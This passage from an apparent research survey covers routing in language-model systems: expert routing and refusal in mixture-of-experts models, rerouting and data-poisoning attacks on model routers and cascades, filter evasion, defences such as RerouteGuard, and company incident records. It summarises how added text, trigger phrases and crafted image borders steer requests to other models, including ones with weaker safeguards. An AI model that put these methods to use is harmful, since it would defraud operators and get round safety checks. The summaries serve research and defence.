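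Developers have since adopted the method. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. The report discusses models that use one expert per layer, where a swap replaces the whole expert output. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes model-training software that includes replay as an option and extends it to conversations with many turns.

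Replay has a drawback when the gating network changes during training. *PR2* (2026) notes that training may keep using experts chosen by an older version of the network, so the experts that the updated network would choose can go without training.

### Whether refusal depends on a few experts

If a model relied on a handful of experts to refuse harmful requests, a small change in routing could have serious effects. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for such experts in gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Mixtral 8x7B. They gave each model 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and counted how often each expert ranked first in its layer over the last five tokens of a prompt. For each expert, they then calculated the difference between its frequencies on harmful and harmless prompts.

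In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts came first about equally often for both kinds of prompt, but a few showed large differences. In Mixtral, the differences were spread over many more experts. Marbut and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which for shares pᵢ that add up to 1 is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one expert accounts for everything and rises as the shares even out. With natural logarithms, four equal shares give 1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17. These are the results without a system prompt, meaning without standing instructions from the developer:

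| Model | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts had to become generalists because they are fewer and larger. That is plausible, but a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't establish it. Another likely reason for Mixtral's lack of specialisation, mentioned by Wang and colleagues, is that its developers may have started the experts as copies of part of an ordinary model.

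The contrast also depends on counting only the top expert. When Marbut and colleagues counted every expert the model used, the entropy of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE rose considerably, so the differences were less concentrated than they first appeared. In gpt-oss-20b, the top-ranked expert had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so counting only the top expert leaves out others that contribute almost as much.

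The researchers then tested whether the experts with large differences mattered more for refusal by intervening on those experts and on randomly chosen others, and measuring how often the model complied with harmful requests. In gpt-oss-20b without a system prompt, compliance averaged 32% for the selected experts and 12% for the random ones. In OLMoE the figures were 27% and 28%, and in Mixtral intervening on the selected experts did not produce significantly more compliance either. Intervening on a whole layer usually had a larger effect than intervening on its experts, particularly when the system prompt contained safety instructions. Some of the refusal behaviour therefore probably lies outside the experts, perhaps in the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier text.

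Safety training can also work by changing which experts a model uses. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ordinary safety training, 99% to 100% of OLMoE's responses to three kinds of manipulated harmful request were harmless. When the researchers made the trained model read each request with its original choice of experts, the share of harmless responses fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the improvement had evidently come from avoiding certain experts without making them safe.

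Liang and colleagues retrained the experts that were most active when refusals failed, about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. The resulting model stayed at least 94% harmless with its original routing. Restoring those experts to their old state cut the harmless rate from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts cut it only to 92%. Transplanting the retrained experts into the original model raised the rate from 10% to 74%.

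These tests show that the repair was in the retrained experts, which is partly expected because the training concentrated on them. The tests don't establish that refusal depends on equally few experts in a model with ordinary safety training.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can still change how it routes harmful requests. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found this in three models. The further the routing moved from the original, the more often the models gave unsafe answers. They then added a penalty for this movement. After training on data that included harmful examples, OLMoE gave unsafe answers to 62% of harmful requests without the penalty and 5% with it. For gpt-oss-20b, trained only on harmful examples, the figures were 84% and 7%.

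This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers changed the routing and the behaviour changed too. But a gating network selects experts based on the hidden state, so a penalty that preserves those selections may also preserve other parts of the hidden state that matter for refusal.

Several 2026 papers, including work by Liang and colleagues, also report inputs that change which experts a model selects and weaken its refusals. This is a separate problem from attacks on routers that choose between whole models.

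### What a correlation with an expert can prove

When a gating network chooses an expert more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, the hidden states for the two sets must differ, but the difference may be unrelated to harm. If the harmful set contains more questions about explosives, for instance, an expert that mostly handles chemistry will be chosen more often for that set. Even an expert that does respond to harm may only help recognise it, while other parts of the model produce the refusal. Marbut and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why their routing counts predicted the effects of intervention poorly.

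The lack of a correlation can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the later layers, the model used nearly the same experts to read both texts, but its choices diverged once it began answering the question. In another test, removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers barely affected how well the model predicted prompt text but made it considerably worse at predicting answers. A count based on the last few tokens of a prompt, like the one in the refusal study, could therefore miss an expert that matters only once the model starts writing its refusal.

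Changing or disabling an expert can reveal what it does, and some designs make this easier. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model built from very small experts, 15% of which specialised in a single kind of content, such as time, places or money. Changing individual experts altered the model's output in ways that matched their specialities. The experts in gpt-oss-20b have about 25 million parameters each and do many unrelated things, so disabling one could stop refusals by damaging something else that refusal depends on. To rule that out, researchers would have to use harmful and harmless prompts on the same subjects, disable randomly chosen experts that handle as many tokens for comparison, and check that the model's other abilities are intact.

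## Attack experiments against model routers

People can cause misroutes on purpose because a model router usually bases its choice on text that users write. In a rerouting attack, someone adds text to a request but leaves the question unchanged, so that the router picks the model the attacker wants.

### Who gains and who pays

Most of the experiments concern attackers who want the expensive model. Suppose a company charges 3 cents per request for an assistant with two models, one costing 1 cent per request and the other 10 cents. If the router sends 20% of requests to the expensive model, the average cost is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 cents, and the company makes 0.2 cents per request. It loses 7 cents per request on a customer who always gets the expensive model. Shafran and colleagues call this kind of attack arbitrage. Someone who wants to hurt the company could use the same method to run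 up its bill. Both attackers need only control over part of the prompt, which every customer has.

Someone who pays a routing service directly for whichever model it uses gains nothing from the attack, because it would only raise their own bill. The businesses at risk are those that use a router but charge their customers a flat fee or nothing.

An attacker may instead want to make other people's answers worse. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that this attacker intercepts requests on their way to the router and adds text that sends them to the weak model. The operator saves money and so may not notice anything wrong. This attack requires far more access than arbitrage does, and anyone who can rewrite other people's messages could do worse things with them. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) describe how an attacker can harm other users without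 touching their requests, by forcing enough calls to the expensive model to slow the service for everyone who shares it.

A user with an ordinary account can also try to steer a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. In that case the user gains, and other people may suffer the harm. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, success varied widely between routers.

### Why added text changes the route

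A router has to cost much less to run than the models it chooses between, so it is usually a small classifier. Its score depends on the whole text, including anything an attacker added, and the attacker only has to move that score across the threshold to change which model answers. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a router gave the strong model a score of 0.36 on a question about the capital of France, so the weak model would have answered. Added text raised the score to 0.56, and the question went to GPT-4.

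A small change in a request's score may be enough to reroute it. One of the routers that Zhang and colleagues attacked compares each new request with similar past ones. The added text raised this router's estimate of the strong model's chance of winning by only 1.6 percentage points on average, yet about 90% of the requests meant for the weak model switched to the strong one. The router evidently gives many requests almost the same score, so a small increase moves them over the threshold.

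Routers also respond to surface features, such as the keywords that Kassem and colleagues added. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) noticed that the requests most likely to go to the strong model tend to be longer and to share a certain structure. An attacker can imitate such features without making the question harder. Zhang and colleagues examined one router's internal representations of about 1,100 simple requests and a similar number of complex ones. Requests with the added text formed a cluster closer to the ordinary complex requests than to the simple ones.

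Shafran and colleagues tried telling the router outright that a request was complex, but this did not work well, presumably because a classifier scores text and doesn't follow instructions. The added text disrupted the large models much less than the router. They usually ignored it, and sometimes noted that part of the message looked jumbled before answering the question.

### One text for every request

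Shafran and colleagues attacked the four routers that Ong and colleagues released with RouteLLM. They set each router's threshold so that about half of ordinary requests would go to the strong model. They then used each router's scores to produce ten texts for it, and put the same text in front of every test request. The table shows the percentage of requests originally routed to the weak model that switched to the strong model.

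| Router | Conversation (MT-Bench) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Language model | 73 | 95 | 94 |

Adding the text did not move any request from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker could add it to every request without first working out which ones would otherwise go to the weak model.

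Many attackers can't see a router's scores, so the researchers also created texts using one router and tested them on the other three. When they made a separate text for each request, an average of 80% of weak-model requests switched to the strong model on MT-Bench, 75% on GSM8K and 63% on MMLU. The rates for individual pairs of routers ranged from 11% to 100%. All four routers relied on the same collection of human votes, which probably helped the texts transfer. A router that a company trained on its own data might be harder to attack this way.

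Arbitrage helps only if the added text does not make the answer worse and the strong model is noticeably better than the weak one. In the main tests, the strong model was Llama 3.1 8B, which got 57% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with 33% for the weak model. The attack raised the whole system's accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%. Those scores are higher than the strong model's 57%, so part of the increase must have another cause, perhaps the small sample of 100 problems. On MMLU, the two models were almost equally good, and accuracy hardly changed. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the attack raised GSM8K accuracy from 62–68% to 85–90%.

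### Attacks on commercial routers

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried the same texts on three commercial routers, using the 72 MT-Bench requests. They could not see how any of these routers worked.

| Router | Requests already going to the strong model | Weak-model requests that switched | Cost after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79% to 91% | 1.7 times as high |
| Not Diamond | 82% | 15% to 21% | not reported |
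| OpenRouter | 4% | all or none, depending on the text | up to 8 times as high |

Not Diamond resisted best, but it was already sending most requests to the strong model, so an attacker had little to gain. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 texts moved every request from Llama 3 70B to GPT-4o and the other 31 had no effect, so an attacker who could try several would need to find only one that worked.

Tang and colleagues designed their attack for someone who can see only which model a router picks. They sent each target router 120 requests, which cost $0.98 on OpenRouter, and trained a stand-in router to imitate its choices. They then used the stand-in to produce the added text. The table gives the percentage of requests that went to expensive models, averaged over six test sets, three of which were not used to prepare the attack.

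| Router | No added text | Shafran and colleagues' method | Tang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, BERT | 40 | 77 | 89 |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 56 | 88 | 95 |
| GraphRouter | 64 | 63 | 87 |
| P2L | 67 | 59 | 74 |
| RouterDC | 72 | 87 | 94 |
| OpenRouter | 27 | 44 | 74 |

The effect on OpenRouter depended heavily on the questions. The share of questions sent to expensive models rose from 12% to 89% on MMLU but only from 57% to 61% on ArenaHard, a set of demanding user requests. The average price per token rose to 2.7 times its normal level on MMLU and 2.9 times on another set. On P2L, a stock phrase that people often add to prompts worked as well as the new method.

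The attack depends on knowing which model the router picked. Tang and colleagues note that routing services usually reveal this so that customers can check their bills. Hiding it would make misroutes harder for developers to find, and it might not stop attackers, since Shafran and colleagues expect that response times could reveal which model was used.

The evidence on GPT-5 is weaker. ChatGPT's Auto setting, which Tang and colleagues call GPT-5-Auto, chose between quick answers and slower reasoning without showing which it had used. The researchers asked it 50 questions with and without a text they had produced for OpenRouter. A language model acting as judge preferred the answer given with the added text in 32 of the 50 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 15. The added text also made the wording of the answers more like that of the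 reasoning mode, though it could have done so without changing the route. The clearest sign of a changed route is a single example, in which GPT-5-Auto gave a quick wrong answer without the text and a right one after 51 seconds of reasoning with it. The text probably changed the route at least some of the time, but the test can't show how often.

### Pushing requests to the weaker model

Zhang and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM routers, trying to move requests from the weak model (Mixtral 8x7B) to the strong one (GPT-4o) and vice versa. One attacker could see the router's scores, while the other had no access to the router and used a language model to write text with the features of complex or simple requests. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that switched models.

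| Router | To strong, scores visible | To strong, no access | To weak, scores visible | To weak, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99 | 90 | 74 | 39 |
| Matrix factorization | 99 | 63 | 95 | 77 |
| Similarity-based | 90 | 79 | 71 | 18 |
| Language model | 86 | 41 | 10 | 30 |

The figures for attackers without access are probably too high, because the researchers found their examples of complex requests using the same four routers they then attacked.

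Getting requests sent to the weak model was mostly harder than getting them sent to the strong one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because almost any added text makes a request look more complex. On MMLU, one attempt against the language-model router instead reduced the weak model's share of requests from 50% to 32.5%. The matrix factorization router was the exception. When the attacker could see its scores, the attack cut the system's accuracy on GSM8K from 38% to 15%, close to the weak model's 14%.

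### Router types and poisoned training data

Lin and colleagues tested which kind of router best resists attack. Without access to the router, their attack sent 69% of simple requests to the strong model when the router was a language model, 37% when it used matrix factorization and 30% when it was similarity-based. With full access to the language-model router, the figure rose to 76.5%. These percentages include simple requests that the router would have sent to the strong model without the attack.

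Lin and colleagues concluded that routers without trained parameters, such as the similarity-based one, are the most robust. The other experiments give little support for this when the attack is on a finished router. Zhang and colleagues used Lin and colleagues' method against the similarity-based router and changed the routing of 79% of the GSM8K problems. The two teams used different questions and set the threshold differently, and this router's scores are so close together that the position of the threshold matters a great deal.

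The conclusion is better supported for data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the router's training data. Lin and colleagues added a short phrase to a tenth of the simple requests in the training data and relabelled them to favour the strong model. A router trained on this data should behave normally until a request contains the phrase.

| Router | Requests with the phrase that went to the strong model | Relative loss of accuracy on ordinary requests |
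|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based | 0% | 0% |
| Matrix factorization | 85.9% | 0.2% |
| Language model | 97.9% | 4.8% |

A company that tested the matrix factorization router only on ordinary requests would probably not notice the attack. The similarity-based router has no trained parameters that could store a link between the phrase and the strong model, and even a much longer phrase succeeded against it only 1.3% of the time.

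The researchers edited the dataset themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could get poisoned examples into it. They argue that an outsider could, because anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, the site that supplied RouteLLM's training data, and they cite studies in which rigged votes changed the site's rankings. But the attacker would need a lot of votes. If half of the roughly 80,000 comparisons behind RouteLLM concerned simple requests, a tenth of those would be 4,000.

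Attackers can influence a router more directly if the company running it retrains it on its own traffic. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that someone who sends many requests and can influence their recorded outcomes may be able to bias the router's next version. Retraining can also reinforce mistakes without an attacker, because a router that keeps sending one kind of request to a model that handles it badly collects few examples of another model doing better.

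### Attacks on cascades

In a cascade, the choice of model depends on the weak model's answer, so an attacker has to influence that answer or the component that judges it. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put a specially designed border around a picture, leaving the picture itself intact, so that the weak model became unsure of its answer and the cascade called the strong one. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, the probability that a small Gemma model assigned to its chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. The user gets the strong model's answer, and the provider pays for both models.

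To design the border, the attacker needs access to the inner workings of the weak model or a closely related model, which is realistic when the weak model is open. The attacker doesn't need to know how the cascade measures confidence or what threshold it uses. The same border also works on new images, so attacking each further request takes almost no extra effort.

Sun, Chen and Li attacked text cascades in 33 configurations, adding text that affected both the weak model and the component that scores its answers. If the scorer accepts a wrong answer, the question never reaches the strong model. If it rejects a good one, the provider pays for an unnecessary second answer. In the worst cases, the attacks cut accuracy by 84.6%, raised token costs by 148.9% or more than doubled the running time. These are maximums from separate attacks, so they are a poor guide to the typical damage.

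### Filtering unusual text

Early attack texts looked like gibberish, so screening for unusual text was an obvious defence. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the n tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ).

Shafran and colleagues tested a filter with a perplexity cutoff of 55, which is the perplexity of a text in which every token has a probability of 1 in 55. The filter caught 97% of attacked GSM8K requests and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones.

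The researchers then acted as an attacker who knows about the filter and produced texts with normal perplexity. At the same cutoff, the filter caught none of the requests carrying the new text they examined. A different cutoff would have helped only a little. On GSM8K, the filter ranked an attacked request as more unusual than an ordinary one about two thirds of the time, and on the other two test sets it did little better than chance. Evading the filter made the attack less successful. On MMLU, the success rate fell from 90% to 59% against the similarity-based router, but only from 78% to 74% against the matrix factorization router.

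Attackers can also evade a perplexity filter by using readable sentences from the start. Zhang and colleagues found that such a filter caught none of the attack texts that a language model had written.

Three other existing defences also failed to solve the problem. Prompt-Guard, a classifier that detects manipulated prompts, flagged nearly all the ordinary requests as well. Llama Guard, which detects unsafe content, did no better than guessing. Letting four routers vote stopped almost no attacks, because the same texts worked against all of them.

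Tang and colleagues tested their attack against only one defence, which breaks up the added text by inserting spaces. In the worst case for the attacker, the defence cut the share of requests reaching expensive models from 83% to 73%. The researchers hadn't adapted the attack to this defence, so an attacker who did might see a smaller drop.

### RerouteGuard

Zhang and colleagues built their own defence, RerouteGuard, a small classifier that runs before the router. It pairs each new request with four ordinary ones and classifies each pair as the same kind or different kinds. If most comparisons suggest an attack, it blocks the request. The check takes about 0.009 seconds.

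RerouteGuard labeled over 99% of requests correctly in tests where half the requests were attacks. The classifier had not seen the attack texts used in these tests, but they were produced by the same three methods as those in its training data. The result doesn't show how well it would recognize attacks made with a new method. Tang and colleagues published their attack method three months later and did not test it against RerouteGuard.

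Real traffic would contain far fewer attacks, so false flags would matter more. The paper reports an average false positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. At 2.5%, if one request in 1,000 were an attack, only about 4% of flags would be correct even if RerouteGuard caught every attack. RerouteGuard also wrongly flagged 4% of a separate set of genuinely complex requests, which most need the strong model.

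The operator could reduce the harm to wrongly flagged users by sending flagged requests to the weak model, an option that Shafran and colleagues mention for their own filter. These users would still get an answer, and an attacker would gain nothing. An operator that only wants to protect its budget has less reason to accept many false flags than the designer of a safety classifier does.

Unlike most of the defences in these papers, RerouteGuard was tested against attackers who knew about it. Without it, their attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. With it, attackers who could see only the scores of the router and of RerouteGuard never succeeded, while those with full access to both succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. The zero success rate is encouraging but may not last, because the researchers tried only one way of balancing fooling the router against fooling RerouteGuard, and a determined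 attacker would try many.

### Limits for each user

Shafran and colleagues also suggest watching for users whose requests go to the strong model unusually often and adjusting the threshold for each of them, but they did not test this.

Such users would be easy to spot if all users asked similar questions. If 20% of ordinary requests go to the strong model, and requests are independent, the chance that ten in a row do so is about one in ten million. But someone who asks only about difficult mathematics would produce the same pattern without attacking the router. A threshold that adapts to each user would then give this person worse answers than other users would get to the same questions.

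A fixed allowance limits losses without having to recognise the attack. With the prices in the first example, a limit of 20 strong-model answers a day would keep the loss on one customer to $1.40 a day, even if the attacker knew the rule. However, as Shafran and colleagues point out, an attacker could open a new account for every request, so a limit works best where accounts cost money or require proof of identity.

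Operators can also reduce how much an attacker gains from controlling the score. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* advises against letting a router that reads untrusted text relax its own rules. For example, if a request comes from a free account, the application can rule out the most expensive model regardless of the request's text.

### Missing evidence from real services

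The four main studies of these attacks document no case of a real service losing money to one. Zhang and colleagues write that malicious attackers hijacked GPT-5's router, but they report no resulting loss. Their source is a post in which the security company Adversa AI announced a vulnerability.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. An attacked request looks to the operator like a hard question, and the only trace may be a higher bill. But one person gains just a few cents per request, and many services let paying users choose the strong model themselves. The attack makes more sense for someone who automates many requests or resells the answers.

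Little research covers how to defend routers against attack. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (October 2026) cites only Shafran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues on the subject. The four main studies did not test Microsoft's or Cloudflare's routers, and most of the commercial routers they did test date from 2024. An operator could look for past attacks by searching its logs for unusual text that recurs across unrelated requests, then running those requests through the router again without that text. If many of them switched to the cheap model, the text was probably added to change the route.

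## Company records of routing by difficulty and by server

Companies' records cover requests from real users, on a much larger scale than benchmarks and attack experiments, where researchers choose the requests. The best-known case is the router that OpenAI built into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, when the service had about 700 million weekly users. A month later, Anthropic published a more precise account of a different failure, in which requests went to the wrong servers.

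### What the GPT-5 router chose between

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose between gpt-5-main, a fast model for most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. The choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model handled further requests.

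OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. These signals can conflict, because users may prefer a wrong answer. Only paying users had a model picker at launch, so the switching signal probably came mostly from them.

The system card reports separate results for the two models, which helps to estimate how much worse a response is when a request goes to the wrong one. On short factual questions without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and gpt-5-main got 46%. This 9-point gap may overstate the typical loss, since ChatGPT can search the web and a working router would mostly give gpt-5-main easier questions. When testers used a known jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, on requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave an unsafe response 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking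 0.5%.

### The outage at launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of launch day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber." He added that OpenAI was changing how the "decision boundary" worked so that users would get the right model more often. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the post on his blog.

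The outage and the decision boundary are separate problems. During the outage, the software that switches models wasn't working, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reports that some requests didn't reach the reasoning model. This could happen without a classifier misjudging those requests. The decision boundary determines what a working router does, so changing it was an attempt to reduce ordinary misrouting. Altman's post didn't include the number of requests affected by either problem.

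User complaints can't supply that number. Axios describes people posting GPT-5's simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, but also people who wanted GPT-4o back. It adds that the fast model was a much smaller advance than the reasoning model, so some poor answers probably came from requests that the router had handled as intended. On August 15, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer because users had found it too reserved, which better routing would not necessarily have fixed.

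Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to ask for more reasoning. On August 12, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users gained a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and GPT-4o returned for all paying users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that hovering over the regenerate button showed which model had written an answer. Users who suspected a misroute could check which model had answered, then ask again in Thinking mode.

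### How many users reached a reasoning model

On August 10, in a post also quoted by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison took this as a sign that few people had used the old model picker to switch from GPT-4o.

The router probably caused much of the increase among free users, but it wasn't the only change. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Altman gave the figures while explaining why OpenAI was raising the limits on reasoning models. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could also choose a reasoning model themselves.

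The figures count people, not messages. If each free user sent ten messages a day, and the 7% each got one reasoned answer, only 0.7% of messages would have gone to the reasoning model. The increase also doesn't show that the right messages reached that model, since random routing could have produced it.

### Withdrawal from the free plan

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for users of the free plan and of Go, a cheap subscription. Their questions now went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. The explanations for the change come from sources of very different quality:

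| Explanation | Source |
|---|---|
| It gives users the most choice | OpenAI's release notes |
| Free and Go users prefer the standard chat experience | OpenAI's statement to WIRED |
| The router reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning can take minutes | An unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported by WIRED |
| It saves OpenAI money | Interpretation by journalists |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* includes the two WIRED items and also points to the cost of sending more questions to expensive models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* makes the cost argument more strongly and suggests that OpenAI expected many free users not to notice which model they had. Neither article gives a figure for the savings or for the drop in daily users. OpenAI told WIRED that it might bring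 the router back for free users once the technology improved.

These explanations are compatible, and none of them requires the router to have misjudged difficulty. Suppose the fast model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in 3 seconds, while the reasoning model has a 90% chance but takes 63 seconds and costs 2 cents more. The best route depends on what counts:

- On accuracy alone, the reasoning model is better by 10 percentage points.
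- A user who would give up 1 point of accuracy to save 5 seconds values the extra minute at 12 points, so the fast model is better.
- An operator willing to pay 0.1 cents for each point of accuracy would pay 1 cent for the improvement, so the fast model is better again.

A benchmark that graded only accuracy would count the fast route as an error, even though the user and the operator might both prefer it. But a user who steps away after asking the question loses nothing by waiting and should get the reasoning model. The router can't distinguish these two users from the text of the question.

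After the automatic choice ended, free users with hard questions still got the fast model unless they knew to ask for the reasoning model. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users had used a reasoning model on a given day. The fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was newer, which would have offset some of the loss.

OpenAI made a similar tradeoff between speed and reasoning within GPT-5.2 Thinking. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the thinking time at two settings because users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the thinking time at the Extended setting and didn't restore it until February 4. Until then, people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it, even though their requests went to the model they had selected.

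### How ChatGPT chooses at the end of 2026

Automatic switching lasted longer on the paid plans. In March 2026, OpenAI made it an option in a configuration menu. On September 14, OpenAI ended it for Plus and Pro as well, except for switches made for safety reasons. OpenAI gave no reason for the September change in its release notes.

By early December 2026, most individual ChatGPT users chose the reasoning level themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Instant, Medium and High for Plus subscribers, with further levels on more expensive plans. Free and Go users have a Think button for harder questions.

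Business workspaces are an exception. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically in these workspaces when Instant is selected, and users can control this in the settings. The extra reasoning may count against the user's allowance, so if ChatGPT mistakes an easy question for a hard one, the user may have less reasoning left for a question that needs it.

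Some automatic choices of model don't depend on a request's difficulty. For example, when subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level.

OpenAI also introduced a shortcut for easy questions in April 2026. If a common factual question doesn't seem to need a personal response and ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready, it gives that answer without consulting the user's past chats or memory. If it misjudges the question, a user whose earlier messages mattered could get a correct but generic answer. Users can turn the feature off.

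Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking. This could make automatic reasoning more acceptable, because users can read the first part of an answer without waiting for the rest. If free users left because of the wait, the case for a router is somewhat stronger now than in December 2025.

### Anthropic's misrouted servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a bug that sent requests to the wrong servers. Starting on August 5, some ordinary requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens. No classifier had misread these requests, but the server configuration was wrong for them and the answers were worse.

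The bug at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong group of servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It was much less common on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

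About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. An error rate of only 0.8% per message would be enough to affect 30% of users after about 45 messages each, if the rate were constant and the errors independent.

The errors weren't independent because Anthropic's routing was sticky. Once the wrong server had answered a request, later messages in the conversation were likely to go to the same server. As a result, some users got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

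### Why the fault took weeks to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the bug appeared, and finished installing it on its own platforms and Google's by September 16. The installation on Amazon's platform was still unfinished when the postmortem came out.

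Anthropic's tests hadn't caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault was also small enough to be hard to see. In a 500-question benchmark, a 0.8% misrouting rate would have sent four questions to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers had been wrong as a result, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points, while chance can easily move a score near 80% by 3 points in either direction. Testing a single server from the correct group would not have revealed the fault.

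Two other bugs, both introduced in late August, made the diagnosis harder. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other disrupted how Claude selected its next word. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's server change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

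Specific reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the faults. The company said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. These tests should help with such faults because they would pass through the same routing as real requests. But a test would need many requests, or a record of which server answered each one, to detect an error rate below 1%.

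### Missing comparisons and selective disclosure

Neither company's record includes the comparison needed to measure the harm from misrouting. OpenAI removed the router from the free plan on the day it released GPT-5.2, so comparing users before and after that date would mix the effects of the two changes. A fair test would keep the router for a randomly chosen group of free users and remove it for the rest. OpenAI reports in its system card that it used early tests of this kind, called A/B tests, to measure how often GPT-5 flattered its users. The reported fall in daily users may have come from a similar test, but the public accounts give neither its size nor a comparison group.

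Anthropic published how many requests were misrouted, but not how much worse the answers were. Comparing its own service with Amazon's, where the routing bug was far rarer, wouldn't isolate that bug's effect, because the other two bugs didn't affect Amazon's platform.

Companies also choose which failures to describe. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail but did so this time because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Companies may never disclose smaller faults that caused few complaints, so outsiders can't tell from published cases how common such faults are. They may not even know that a router exists. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea behind GPT-5's design dated from around 2018 and that GPT-4 might have used routing too.

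Official pages can also be inconsistent about which model a user gets. OpenAI's release notes for October 7, 2026 list GPT-6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in early December.

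## Company records of safety classifiers that switch the model or the rules

The routers in the previous section were meant to send each question to the best model for it. Safety classifiers and policy selectors can deliberately divert a request from the best model because of its subject or who seems to be asking. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced four prominent systems of this kind since September 2025.

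| System | What the classifier labels | What the label triggers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safety router | Messages on sensitive or emotional topics | A more cautious model answers | One message |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Accounts that may belong to someone under 18 | Rules for teenagers apply | Until the prediction changes or the user proves their age |
| GPT-5.3-Codex cyber checks | Accounts with suspicious cybersecurity activity | GPT-5.2 answers | Until the account regains access |
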